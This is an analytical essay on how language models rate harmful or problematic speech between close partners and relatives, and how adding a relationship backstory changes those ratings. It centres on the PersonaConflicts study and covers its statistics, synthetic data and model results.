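# Language models as raters of harmful communication between people, and the effect of telling them about the relationship

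## How a language model rates a conversation

In *Words Like Knives*, Shen, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) use one exchange to show how much the meaning of a remark depends on the history of the two speakers. A daughter asks to spend the weekend at a friend's house, and her mother replies, "You should spend more time at home with me." If the mother has controlled her daughter for years, the remark is one more restriction. If the mother has just lost a friend, it is closer to a plea for company. If the daughter has lied about her evenings out and spent them getting drunk, the mother is simply worried.

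Researchers now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make such judgments in bulk when they label conversations for study, and designers build the models into chat applications. *SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes an application for couples that detects verbal aggression in a message and suggests a revision. Like a human rater, the model follows written instructions to give a score or label to a piece of conversation, usually a turn, which is one speaker's single contribution. Researchers have begun to test whether the model's ratings are closer to people's when it also receives the history of the relationship.

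### From a prompt to a number

The researcher writes a rating prompt containing an instruction, a scale, usually some definitions and a few worked examples, and the turn to be rated. The model returns a number or a label. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the main scale gives each turn a problematic rating from 1 ("Not problematic at all") to 4 ("Very problematic"). In their worked examples, "Thanks for doing your part!" scores 1, "You need to try harder" scores 3 and "You're such an idiot" scores 4. The model must return only the number, without its reasoning, in a format that another program can read. A separate prompt produces an emotional impact rating, a prediction of whether the turn will make the listener feel worse, the same or better.

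Shen and colleagues gave the models either a single turn or the turn with the whole conversation, each with and without a relationship backstory, a short narrative of the speakers' shared past. A positive backstory makes one chosen speaker's conduct look more understandable, and a negative one makes it look more blameworthy. Prompts with a backstory also include extra worked examples. One of these is the mother's sentence, rated 4 if the speaker has been emotionally controlling and 2 if the speaker is grieving. The prompt therefore already contains the answer to the opening case, so a correct rating there is little evidence of a model's ability. A sympathetic history does not always lower a rating by much. "You should move on with your life" drops only from 4 to 3 when it comes from a blunt friend who means well.

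*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used other ways to get a number out of a model. Two Claude models chose among four answers, from "very toxic" to "not toxic", and separately gave a rating from 0 to 100. For openly available models, whose internal probabilities anyone can inspect, the score was the probability of the two toxic answers. Turning such a score into a verdict requires a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off matters a good deal. With the cut-off at one half, the open model Qwen flagged 57% of a set of news comments, while human raters had called 7.6% of the same comments toxic.

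Language models are taking over this work from classifiers, which are programs trained only to score text. The best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, built with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team and launched in 2017. A website sends it a short text and gets back a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1, free of charge. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, and criticized how researchers had used it. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers, so results from different years did not match. When one team rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 of them changed from toxic to non-toxic. Perspective also scores each text without information about the speaker, the listener or the earlier turns, so the mother's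 sentence would get the same score in every family.

Perspective shuts down on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and it offers users no direct help with the move. On the support forum for Discourse, which makes software for online communities, operators who ask about a replacement are advised to use general language models with automation rules. Unlike Perspective, these models accept any text that fits in their prompt, including family history.

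### Tone, harm and intent

A score of 3 can refer to tone (how someone says something), harm (what it does to the listener) or intent (what the speaker wanted). A father who screams "Get back!" at a child near a busy road has a harsh tone but does no harm. "I told your friends you weren't feeling well, so you can stay in with me" is gentle, but may be one step in cutting a person off from everyone else.

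Shen and colleagues define the problematic rating as potential harm to the listener, but they have the model assess "overall tone and potential harm" in one number. Their notes on the worked examples make the definition even less clear. They explain the rating for "You need to try harder" by its directive tone, and the one for "You're such an idiot" by its lack of constructive intent. A model could follow these instructions and still score a softly worded threat too low, and nobody could tell from the number which consideration had determined it. The emotional impact rating is clearer because it concerns only the listener. The human participants in the study judged intent separately, for a whole conversation at a time, but the models did not.

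Perspective had the same problem. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude and "likely to make people leave a discussion", but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the people who labeled the training data could mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. It is also doubtful that toxic comments make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there.

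### Rosenberg's kinds of speech

A rater can also classify a remark instead of scoring it. Shen and colleagues took their categories from Nonviolent Communication (NVC), a method that the clinical psychologist Marshall Rosenberg developed for emotionally charged conversations. Rosenberg describes five kinds of what he calls "life-alienating" speech in *Communication That Blocks Compassion* (2024), a chapter of his book *Nonviolent Communication*. Shen and colleagues call these kinds violent and contrast them with five constructive ones. The examples below come from Rosenberg or the rating prompts.

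| | Kind | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | Moralistic judgment | labels someone as bad or wrong | "The problem with you is that you're too selfish." |
| | Comparison | measures someone unfavorably against others | "No one else is as dramatic as you." |
| | Denial of responsibility | puts the cause of their own act or feeling elsewhere | "I hit my child because he ran into the street." |
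| | Demand | threatens blame or punishment for refusal | "You better do this, or else." |
| | "Deserve" thinking | treats punishment or reward as earned | "He deserves to be punished for what he did." |
| Constructive | Observation | describes an event without judging it | "You didn't wash the dishes." |
| | Feeling | names an emotion without blame | "I feel anxious about the meeting." |
| | Need | states what lies behind the feeling | "I need some quiet time." |
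| | Request | asks for something concrete and accepts a no | "Could you please lower the volume?" |
| | Empathy | checks what the other person feels | "Are you feeling upset?" |

The wording of a turn doesn't reliably show what kind of turn it is. In *Does nonviolent communication education improve empathy in French medical students?*, Epinat-Duclos, Foncelle and colleagues (2021) explain observation with the example of a boy who takes another child's cake. Saying that he ate it is an observation, but saying "he is nasty" is an interpretation. "I feel" can introduce an emotion or an accusation, and Shen and colleagues classify "I feel like you don't love me anymore" as denial of responsibility. Demands are even harder to identify because, for Rosenberg, the threat that makes a sentence a demand may be implicit. Whether the mother's sentence is a demand or a clumsy request therefore depends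 on what happened the last time her daughter refused.

Rosenberg designed NVC to teach people how to talk to each other, and it is not a validated measure of harm. In the chapter he argues mostly from anecdote and what he calls his belief. He does cite the psychologist O.J. Harvey, who sampled literature from many countries and found that the use of words that judge people correlated with violence. Even if that finding is correct, we could not infer from it whether a particular sentence hurts a particular listener.

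Later research mostly concerns whether NVC training helps people. Chan and colleagues write that studies of couples have validated the method. Lazzari, Jean and colleagues (2026) are much less confident in *A systematic review of quantitative studies testing Nonviolent Communication training interventions*, although they have run NVC workshops themselves. They reviewed 31 studies, nearly all of which relied on self-reports. In comparisons with control groups, they found moderate-certainty evidence that training raises empathy and communication competence, and very low-certainty evidence for an effect on anger and aggression. Three studies of how well spouses adjust to each other all had positive results, but only one assigned people at random, and it had twenty participants, ten of whom attended a two-hour workshop while the other ten watched a documentary about drug addiction. The French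 medical students took part in a much larger randomized trial, with about 250 people. The training raised scores on one empathy questionnaire, but the groups did not differ on a second questionnaire or on two tests of perspective-taking.

A validated NVC questionnaire exists, but it measures a person's own habits, such as empathic listening. *The Nonviolent Communication Behaviors Scale* (Fung, Chau and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 412 Chinese and 283 English-speaking adults and found the same three-part structure in both groups. None of these studies tests whether turns of Rosenberg's five kinds hurt people more than other turns do. The message "I told your friends you were ill" contains no insult, comparison or threat, so a model that applied Rosenberg's scheme perfectly could fail to flag it.

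### How researchers score a rater

Researchers judge a model's ratings by comparing them with human reference labels, the ratings that people gave to the same turns. In Shen and colleagues' PersonaConflicts corpus, a collection of simulated quarrels, two paid annotators rated each turn in a subset, and their average rating is the reference. In the news comments that Yue and Vance used, a comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters (most often four people) called it toxic.

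People disagree with each other, so it matters how firm the reference is. When Shen and colleagues' annotators had read a negative backstory, their problematic ratings matched 80% of the time. That sounds high, but the instructions for simulating a conflict allowed each character only one or two hostile turns. If most turns are mild, two people who click on the mild end of the scale without reading will often agree as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

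κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching labels, and p_e is the share expected if both raters assigned labels at random, each at their usual rates. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement (one minus observed over expected disagreement). It also handles more than two raters, missing ratings, and scales on which a 1 against a 4 is a larger disagreement than a 1 against a 2. The 80% agreement corresponds to an alpha of 0.44. With positive backstories, raw agreement was 78% and alpha only 0.34. When two people agree this weakly, the average of their ratings is an imprecise standard for judging a model.

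F1 measures performance on one label at a time. Precision is the share of the model's flags that match the reference labels, recall is the share of harmful turns that the model flags, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. When there are several labels, researchers usually compute an F1 for each and average them. F1 can also measure agreement between two people. For Shen and colleagues' annotators, again with negative backstories, it was 0.62 for moralistic judgment and 0.25 for "deserve" thinking, the rarest kind. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless turns that the model flags as harmful.

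A good overall figure can hide a bad error. Suppose a model rates 1,000 turns from couples' chats, of which 100 are teasing. People find 10% of the turns harmful, among the teasing and among the rest alike. The numbers here are invented:

| Turns | Harmful turns flagged | Harmless turns flagged | False-positive rate | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary | 80 of 90 | 10 of 810 | 1.2% | 97.8% | 0.88 |
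| 100 teasing | 10 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 50% | 55% | 0.17 |
| All 1,000 | 90 of 100 | 55 of 900 | 6.1% | 93.5% | 0.70 |

For the bottom row, people call 10% of turns harmful and the model 14.5%, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.145 + 0.9 × 0.855 = 0.784, and kappa is (0.935 − 0.784) / (1 − 0.784) = 0.70. F1 for the harmful label is 0.73. Most researchers would be content with these figures, even though the model flags 55% of the teasing turns and 10% of the others, while people call both kinds harmful equally often. Anyone who used the model to compare couples would conclude that those who tease the most harm each other the most, a finding produced entirely by the model's errors.

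Yue and Vance found a similar error in models that label news comments. To judge how bad a model's false-positive rate was, they picked one of each comment's human raters at random and scored that person against the majority of the others. This comparison is useful because individual raters also flag harmless comments, so a model's rate is hard to interpret without knowing theirs.

Cohen's d measures the effect of a backstory by comparing the ratings from people who read different versions. It is the difference between the two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of ratings within a group. If people rate a speaker's turns at 2.2 on average after a negative backstory and 2.0 after a positive one, and the standard deviation is 0.8, then d is 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. With thousands of ratings, even a trivial difference can be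 statistically significant, so d is a better guide to whether a difference matters. At 0.25 the groups overlap heavily. If one rating is drawn at random from each group, the one given after the negative backstory will be harsher about 57% of the time, counting ties as half.

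## PersonaConflicts: how a backstory changes people's ratings of the same words

Shen and colleagues found an effect of about that size, d = 0.23, when they gave people the same conversation with different backstories and asked them to rate single turns. The backstory had a much larger effect on what people thought of the speaker. The study needed quarrels between people who know each other well, each with two different backstories. No such collection existed, so Shen and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write one. The PersonaConflicts corpus contains 5,772 conversations and 11,544 backstories.

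### How GPT-4 wrote the quarrels

The characters come from SOTOPIA, a simulation in which language models play people with different personalities and aims. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) describes its 40 characters, each with a personality, an occupation, some public facts (such as owning two cats) and some secrets (such as quietly paying for a student's college). Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of these profiles and asked whether the two characters could plausibly be friends, partners or relatives. This produced 74 relationships, split about evenly among the three kinds.

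Shen and colleagues derived the scenarios for each pair's conversations from Rosenberg's list of basic human needs, which has 39 specific needs in seven categories. Respect, for example, belongs to the category of interdependence. They prepared scenarios that would cause conflict and others that would not. The corpus has 5,772 conversations, which equals 74 pairs × 39 needs × 2 types of scenario, so presumably half of the conversations are not quarrels.

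GPT-4 wrote each conversation in one go, usually 10 to 15 turns. For a quarrel, it had to pick whichever of Rosenberg's five kinds of violent speech suited the scenario for each character. The prompt allowed hostile remarks in "ONLY 1-2 TURNS AT MOST FROM EACH CHARACTER" and required the conflict to be "extremely subtle". Both characters had to share responsibility for the quarrel, and neither could back down. Many of the other instructions concerned style, such as using pet names, letting sentences trail off and not sounding "like a therapist or a robot". For the conversations without conflict, GPT-4 had to "keep the dialogues neutral and ambiguous", so that a backstory could change their meaning.

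GPT-4 received the finished conversation and wrote a positive and a negative backstory for it, each at most a paragraph long. The prompt's suggestions for making the two differ included shifting the blame from one character to the other, implying that one was manipulating the other, and giving the pair "an extremely toxic relationship under the hood" in one version and an extremely good one in the other. The backstories could not mention the conversation, which takes place after them. GPT-4 also named the character whom the two backstories show in a better or worse light, and the results below concern only this character.

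### What people made of them

Shen and colleagues recruited 91 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to rate 120 of the conversations, about 2% of the corpus. Each conversation had two backstories, making 240 versions, and two workers rated each version. 55 workers saw only negative backstories and 36 saw only positive ones, so nobody could compare the two kinds and guess the purpose of the study. Each questionnaire took 17 minutes on average and paid $3.

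Workers read about the characters, read the conversation and then judged it as a whole. They reported how much they sympathized with a character, how understandable they found the character's way of communicating, whether the character meant well toward the other, and whether he or she was a problematic communicator overall. They rated the individual turns after that.

The last column of the table converts each d into the chance of a less favorable rating, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve.

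| Effect of a negative backstory | t | Size of d | Chance of a less favorable rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single turns more problematic | 3.73 | 0.23 | 56% |
| Character more problematic overall | 4.18 | 0.55 | 65% |
| Communication less understandable | 4.70 | 0.61 | 67% |
| Intent toward the other more negative | 4.95 | 0.65 | 68% |
| Less sympathy for the character | 7.05 | 0.92 | 74% |

The backstory changed people's view of the speaker more than their view of the speaker's words. The large effect on sympathy is the least surprising result. Its direction was predictable, because GPT-4 had written one backstory to make the character look bad and the other to make the same character look good, but the effect does show that the workers read the backstories and took them in.

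I would not conclude from the small effect on single turns that history hardly matters to the meaning of a remark. The figure of 0.23 is an average over all of the chosen character's turns. Each character has at most two hostile turns, and most of the others, such as "See you at six", are harmless in any relationship. The effect on ambiguous remarks like the mother's may therefore be much larger. However, the order of the questions could have inflated the measured effect, because a worker who has just called someone a problematic communicator may rate that person's turns more harshly to be consistent.

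The study had no group without a backstory. We therefore know how far apart the two groups' ratings were, but not whether the negative histories made people harsher, the positive ones made them more lenient, or both. This limits what we can learn from the study about the errors a rater makes when it has no history.

Real histories are also rarely so one-sided. A mother can be controlling, recently bereaved and right about her daughter's drinking all at once. GPT-4 had already seen each conversation when it wrote a pair of backstories to force opposite readings of it, so the effects are probably close to the largest a one-paragraph backstory can produce. An ordinary summary of a marriage, with good years and bad ones, would presumably change ratings less.

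### Does sympathy explain the effect?

Shen and colleagues suspected that people judge a speaker more gently when they feel sympathy for him or her. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into two steps that run through a third variable, the mediator. In the first step, a positive backstory went with more sympathy (a coefficient of 0.31). In the second, more sympathy went with a lower rating of the character as a problematic communicator (−0.46). The effect that runs through sympathy is the product of the two:

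0.31 × (−0.46) = −0.14

If the coefficients are standardized, as they usually are in such analyses, this is a modest effect in the expected direction.

Shen and colleagues controlled which backstory a worker read but not how much sympathy the worker felt, so the result doesn't prove that sympathy causes leniency. The judgment could instead affect sympathy. Someone might read the negative backstory, conclude that the mother is a bully who talks to her daughter badly, and lose sympathy for her as a result. Or a worker's dislike of strict parents might lower sympathy and raise the problematic rating at the same time, without either affecting the other.

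Statistics can't determine which of these is right. Cintron and Thoemmes (2026), in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class*, demonstrate this with three correlations. In the model they assume to be true, the effect through the mediator is only 0.04. When they reverse the arrow between mediator and outcome, the effect through the supposed mediator becomes 0.65, and the reversed model fits the data exactly as well. Even if there are no hidden causes, six causal diagrams fit the same three correlations. Randomizing the first variable rules out the diagrams in which something else causes it, but doesn't establish how the other two are causally related. The causal reading of Shen and colleagues' analysis therefore depends on their theory that sympathy comes first. That theory is plausible, but their data fit the alternatives equally well.

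The question matters because a backstory can lower a rating for good or bad reasons. If the daughter has lied about her evenings out, that helps explain what her mother's remark means. If the mother has lost a friend, we pity her, but that does not reduce the harm to her daughter, who may feel just as trapped.

Observers of real relationships may make the same mistake. *An assessment of appraisals of dating relationship conflicts* (2023) summarizes earlier research in which third parties saw less psychological abuse in a partner's behavior when the context made it seem normal or excusable. Sometimes they will have been right, because the context showed that nothing abusive had happened. But someone can have a hard childhood or a bad week at work and still be abusive. If people lower their ratings partly out of pity, a model that doesn't adjust for a sympathetic backstory could judge harm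 more accurately even though it agrees less with the human reference labels.

Shen and colleagues' mediation analysis covers the character's overall rating, not the harm of single turns, so it does not show that pity distorted the turn ratings. A fairly simple experiment could test this by giving the speaker a misfortune unrelated to the listener, such as a broken leg, and checking whether people rate the same turns as less harmful.

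### How firm are the ratings?

Agreement between the workers was modest, and lower with positive backstories than with negative ones. It was slightly higher for emotional impact (alpha of 0.46 with negative backstories and 0.42 with positive) than for the problematic rating. Shen and colleagues suggest that a quarrel in a supposedly good relationship is confusing, so people interpret it in more varied ways. But different workers rated the two sets, so another possible explanation is that the 36 people in the positive group were less careful or less alike.

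Averaging two people's ratings makes the result somewhat more reliable. If alpha measures the reliability of one person's ratings, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of two as 2α / (1 + α). For the problematic rating, averaging raises reliability from 0.44 to 0.61 in the negative set and from 0.34 to 0.51 in the positive set. To reach 0.8, a common target, researchers would need about five raters per turn with negative backstories and about eight with positive ones.

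Agreement on Rosenberg's kinds of speech was more uneven:

| Kind of speech | F1 between raters, negative backstory | F1 between raters, positive backstory |
|---|---|---|
| Moralistic judgment | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Comparison | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Denial of responsibility | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Demand | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| "Deserve" thinking | 0.25 | 0.04 |

These figures overstate how well the raters agreed, because Shen and colleagues calculated them only for turns on which both workers already agreed about whether the turn was problematic. Moralistic judgments are easy to recognize from the words alone, and the backstory made almost no difference to agreement on them. Agreement on demands dropped, as we would expect from Rosenberg's definition, because one reader who has just learned that the speaker is kind may see no implicit threat while another still does. The F1 of 0.04 for "deserve" thinking is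 weaker evidence, because this kind is so rare that a few turns can change F1 a lot. Still, the labels for it under positive backstories are close to useless as a standard for a model.

The significance tests also call for caution because they treat related ratings as independent. Shen and colleagues used independent t-tests, and their test of single turns has 1,083 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to 1,085 turns counted as separate observations. But turns from the same version of a conversation share a backstory and a pair of raters, and each rater worked in only one group. If one rater in the negative group is harsh, the ratings of dozens of turns go up together, and the test counts each as independent evidence that negative backstories matter.

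An effect of d = 0.23 needs about 300 independent observations, split into two equal groups, to reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The 1,085 turns came from at most 91 workers and, judging by the tests on whole conversations, about 234 versions. The number of independent observations lies somewhere between these figures, so the reported p-value of 0.0002 is probably too small, and the effect might not be significant under a stricter test. The effect on sympathy is much more likely to remain significant, because at d = 0.92 about 20 independent observations would be enough.

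One feature of the design works in the opposite direction, which is that both groups rated the same conversations. A test that compared the two versions of each conversation directly would have removed the differences between conversations and detected smaller effects. A mixed model, which estimates separately how much ratings vary between workers and between conversations, could do this and also account for workers who rate harshly. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used mixed linear models in a similar study, where each person rated several social media posts and each post had several raters. Without such an analysis, I consider the direction of the turn-level effect likely and its exact size uncertain.

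### Are the quarrels realistic?

Shen and colleagues give mainly practical reasons for simulating conversations. They knew of no open collection of conflicts between people who are close to each other, and collecting one would be extremely hard without invading people's privacy. They also asked workers whether each simulated conversation and its backstory were believable, and in 87.8% of the answers, workers agreed or strongly agreed. One explained that siblings do fight like this when both need to be right. Another thought that a character's last line made sense only as sarcasm after such an emotional exchange. The researchers used only the believable cases in their later experiments.

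I think an even better argument for simulation is that it lets researchers change the history behind a quarrel while keeping every word the same. A real quarrel has only one history, and two real couples who used the same words will differ in many other ways, so researchers have to invent at least the history. They could, however, attach invented histories to real conversations, so this argument justifies synthetic backstories better than it justifies synthetic dialogue.

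Believability is also a fairly low bar, because every conversation in a collection can be plausible while the collection leaves out much of what happens when people fight. One likely gap arises because GPT-4 wrote the dialogues with access to both characters' profiles. Zhou and colleagues, two of whom also worked on PersonaConflicts, compared this method with having two copies of a model each play one character without access to the other's secrets or goals. Human judges found the single-author conversations more natural, but the characters in them succeeded too easily. When they haggled over a price, they always reached a deal, while separately played characters tended to leave when agreement looked unlikely. People in a real quarrel often misread each other because neither knows what the other is thinking, so a model given both profiles may write smoother misunderstandings than people actually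 have.

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that models used significantly fewer words of disagreement and negation than people did in group conversations. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, found almost the reverse in a simulated dispute. They took 248 conversations in which people played the buyer and seller of a sports jersey meant for a sick nephew, and had each of four models play out 250 versions of the same dispute with matched personalities. Anger scores averaged 0.29 in the human conversations, about 0.47 in GPT-4.1's and about 0.65 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The models' anger also followed a more uniform course from one conversation to the next.

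These results are compatible if models avoid conflict by default and overplay it when the scenario calls for it. Shen and colleagues' instructions about subtlety and the limit on hostile turns were probably meant to prevent overplaying, but they also fix how much hostility a quarrel contains. Real couples don't limit themselves to two hostile turns each, and in some quarrels only one person is hostile. The comparison with Kwon and colleagues is not exact, since they tested newer models on a dispute between strangers, and their human participants were acting too. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026), which uses the same collection of human disputes, also finds only a partial match between models' and people's strategies, which varies by model.

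Researchers can study some private conversations directly. *Realtalk* presents 21 days of real conversations from messaging apps and describes how they differ from model-written dialogue, including in the variety of emotional expression. It is a corpus of open-ended chat, so it would not replace PersonaConflicts, but researchers could use something like it to check whether the simulated conversations sound real. The text would still lack pitch and tone of voice, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge people also use to recognize conflict. This matters less for chat messages than for spoken arguments.

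### Strangers as judges

The workers who rated PersonaConflicts knew the people in it only from a profile and a paragraph. To rate emotional impact, they had to predict how someone else would feel. Li and colleagues tested how well strangers do at a related task. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labeled their own posts with all the emotions they expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people then labeled each post. Agreement between the strangers' majority labels and the posters' own, measured by kappa, ranged from about 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

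Strangers of the same age group, gender and race as the author did slightly better than others, with an average F1 of 0.32 against 0.28. Five language models reached 0.40, mostly because they found more of the emotions the authors reported. Telling the models the author's demographic details improved their results only marginally. A history of the relationship is much more specific than a person's age or race, so it might help more, but testing that would require people who can report what they felt.

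PersonaConflicts cannot provide such a test, because its listeners are fictional and nobody can ask the daughter how her mother's sentence made her feel. A rating of 3 for how problematic a remark is therefore means that two strangers, on average, thought it would do some harm to a person like the one in the profile. The opinion of strangers may be roughly what the designers of a tool that moderates public comments want, but a tool that advises a couple should be judged by what the partner feels. We can't learn from these labels how far a stranger's guess is from that.

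## PersonaConflicts: what three models did with the same backstories

Shen and colleagues gave three language models the same conversations and backstories they had given human raters, then compared the models' ratings with people's. They conclude that models struggle to make meaningful use of a backstory. In their results, however, two of the three models reacted to the backstories more strongly than people did, which suggests a different problem.

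### Three amounts of context

The models were GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 4 Maverick from Meta and Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google. Shen and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a model's output, to 0, so the same prompt should nearly always produce the same rating. Each model rated the turns under three conditions:

1. the turn alone
2. the turn with the whole conversation
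3. the turn with the whole conversation and a relationship backstory

Under each condition the models gave a problematic rating and an emotional impact rating.

The 240 versions that the Mechanical Turk workers rated contain 3,474 turns, and Shen and colleagues used only the believable versions here. Each turn has two human reference labels, one for each backstory. Averaging two workers' ratings of how problematic a turn is can give 2.5, for example, but F1 needs whole labels, and they don't explain how they rounded. Since the two workers disagreed on about a fifth of the turns, the rounding could noticeably affect the scores.

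The models received no backstory in the first two conditions, so they should rate a turn the same way regardless of which set of labels is used to score them. If a model's scores on the two sets differ in these conditions, the difference must come from the workers' labels or the choice of believable versions.

### What the rating prompt teaches

The prompt for the problematic rating has three basic worked examples, rated 1, 3 and 4, so the model gets no example of a 2. It ends with the instruction "DO NOT OUTPUT YOUR REASONING PROCESS".

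Unlike many newer models, these three don't reason silently before answering, so they had to turn a conversation and a paragraph of family history into a number in a single step. This may have made their ratings worse, but it is unclear whether reasoning would have changed how context affected them. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how 22 models change their answers to moral dilemmas when the circumstances change. They ran the main experiment with reasoning switched off, and switching it on made only a marginal difference.

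When there is a backstory, the prompt also tells the model to consider how it "might change interpretation" and adds the mother's sentence and two other remarks, each rated twice:

| Remark | Unfavorable history | Rating | Favorable history | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You should spend more time at home with me." | The speaker has been emotionally controlling | 4 | The speaker is grieving and misses their partner | 2 |
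| "You should move on with your life." | The speaker is cold and dismissive | 4 | The speaker is a blunt friend who means well | 3 |
| "You look better in the other dress." | The speaker is a partner who criticizes appearance | 4 | The speaker is a close friend with fashion sense | 2 |

In these examples, every unfavorable history produces the highest possible rating, and the average gap between the two histories is 1.7 points. None of the examples is a turn like "See you at six", which deserves a 1 in any family. A model that follows this pattern will rate remarks very harshly whenever the speaker has behaved badly before. People's ratings of single turns moved much less, by about 0.18 points (d = 0.23) if their standard deviation was about 0.8. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the examples are all ambiguous remarks and the human figure averages over many harmless ones, but the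 model isn't told that the examples are unusual.

The additional examples also make the results harder to interpret, because Shen and colleagues changed both the backstory and the examples between the second and third conditions. Half of the six added ratings are 4s, which could raise a model's ratings regardless of the backstory. A fourth condition, with the examples but no backstory, would have shown how much of the change comes from the examples alone.

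All three remarks also appear in the prompt that GPT-4 used to write the backstories. Many of the backstories are therefore probably variations on the controlling parent and the blunt but caring friend, so the worked examples fit them better than they would fit a real family's history.

### Scores for the problematic rating

The table gives F1 in percent, where 100 is a perfect match with the human reference labels. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the column to its left.

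| Model | Backstory | Turn alone | With conversation | With conversation and backstory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | positive | 43.57 | 45.96* | 48.07 |
| GPT-4o | negative | 41.59 | 42.98 | 45.56* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | positive | 42.66 | 48.08* | 49.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | negative | 43.83 | 52.75* | 37.38* |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | positive | 42.73 | 45.99* | 46.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | negative | 42.11 | 45.33* | 37.37* |

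It's hard to tell how poor these scores are, because Shen and colleagues don't report the F1 of one worker's problematic ratings against the other's. The workers agreed so weakly that this F1 would be far below 100, and a model that scores 48 might agree with a worker nearly as well as another worker does. The changes between conditions are more informative than the scores.

Adding the conversation raised the score in all six rows, by between 1.4 and 8.9 points. Shen and colleagues write that the improvement was significant for all three models with either kind of backstory, but their table doesn't mark it as significant for GPT-4o with negative backstories. The improvement is not surprising, since a turn like "Fine, do what you want" can settle a small question or end a fight. Newer models also do better with the surrounding dialogue, at least on a related task. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and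 colleagues, 2026) describes a system of software agents that imitate their users' personalities. In one test, models named the emotion in 564 lines of everyday dialogue. Removing the surrounding dialogue from the prompt lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points for each of three models from 2026.

The backstory had much less consistent effects. Positive backstories raised scores by 0.6 to 2.1 points, but none of these gains were significant. Negative backstories raised GPT-4o's score by 2.6 points but lowered Llama's by 15.4 and Gemini's by 8.0, so Llama and Gemini scored lower than when they rated the turn with no context.

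GPT-4o's gain is small compared with the differences that the labels alone can produce. Given the conversation but no backstory, Llama scored 48.08 against one set of labels and 52.75 against the other, with the same prompts. The significance marks don't rule out chance, because Shen and colleagues don't name the test they used, and it may treat related turns as independent, as their tests of the human ratings did. The losses for Llama and Gemini are so large that they are probably not due to chance.

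### Scores for emotional impact

| Model | Backstory | Turn alone | With conversation | With conversation and backstory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | positive | 57.21 | 56.30 | 55.08 |
| GPT-4o | negative | 59.02 | 58.81 | 60.27* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | positive | 49.53 | 55.22* | 54.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | negative | 52.54 | 58.24* | 61.38* |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | positive | 55.26 | 57.89* | 58.64 |
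| Gemini 1.5 Pro | negative | 57.86 | 60.62* | 48.25* |

These scores are higher, partly because the models had only three labels to choose from. The conversation again helped Llama and Gemini, but not GPT-4o. Positive backstories made no significant difference. With negative backstories, GPT-4o and Llama improved slightly, and Gemini's score fell from 60.62 to 48.25.

Llama was evidently able to use the backstories. The negative ones made its problematic ratings much less accurate, but they brought its score for predicting the listener's feelings to 61.38, the best in either table. The results may differ because the question about feelings leaves less room for exaggeration. If a model already expects a remark to make the listener feel worse, learning that the speaker is cruel can't lower that answer any further, but it can still raise the problematic rating from 2 or 3 to 4 on the four-point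 scale. The worked examples for emotional impact are also milder. The mother's sentence makes the listener feel "worse" if she has been controlling and "the same" if she is sad, a difference of only one step.

Shen and colleagues also report that the models tended to overestimate how good a message would make the listener feel. With the three labels numbered from 1 (worse) to 3 (better), GPT-4o's predictions were 0.12 too high on average when the backstory was positive, and Gemini's and Llama's were 0.08 too high. A model that predicted one step too high on 12 of every 100 turns, and correctly on the rest, would have an average error of 0.12. When the backstory was negative, GPT-4o's and Llama's predictions were still slightly too high, but Gemini's were 0.07 too low.

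A tool that warned people before they sent a hurtful message would give too few warnings if it relied on optimistic predictions like these. However, the predictions count as errors only because they differ from strangers' guesses.

### Too lenient or too harsh?

In Shen and colleagues' error analysis, Llama and Gemini rated speech after negative backstories as more problematic than people did. They suggest that the two models lost accuracy because the models took a difficult history as justifying the speaker's behavior and so underrated how problematic harmful speech was. If this were the main cause, the models' ratings would be too low instead. The figures below are a model's rating of how problematic the speech was minus people's rating, on average, so a positive number means that the model was harsher.

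| Model | After a positive backstory | After a negative backstory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.11 | +0.25 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | −0.07 | no significant error | unknown |

Shen and colleagues notice parts of this. They describe Gemini's changes between backstories as more extreme than people's, and they mention in their conclusion that models often overestimate how problematic a turn is. But they don't revise their explanation of the falling scores, and their overall verdict is still that models fail to adjust to the backstory.

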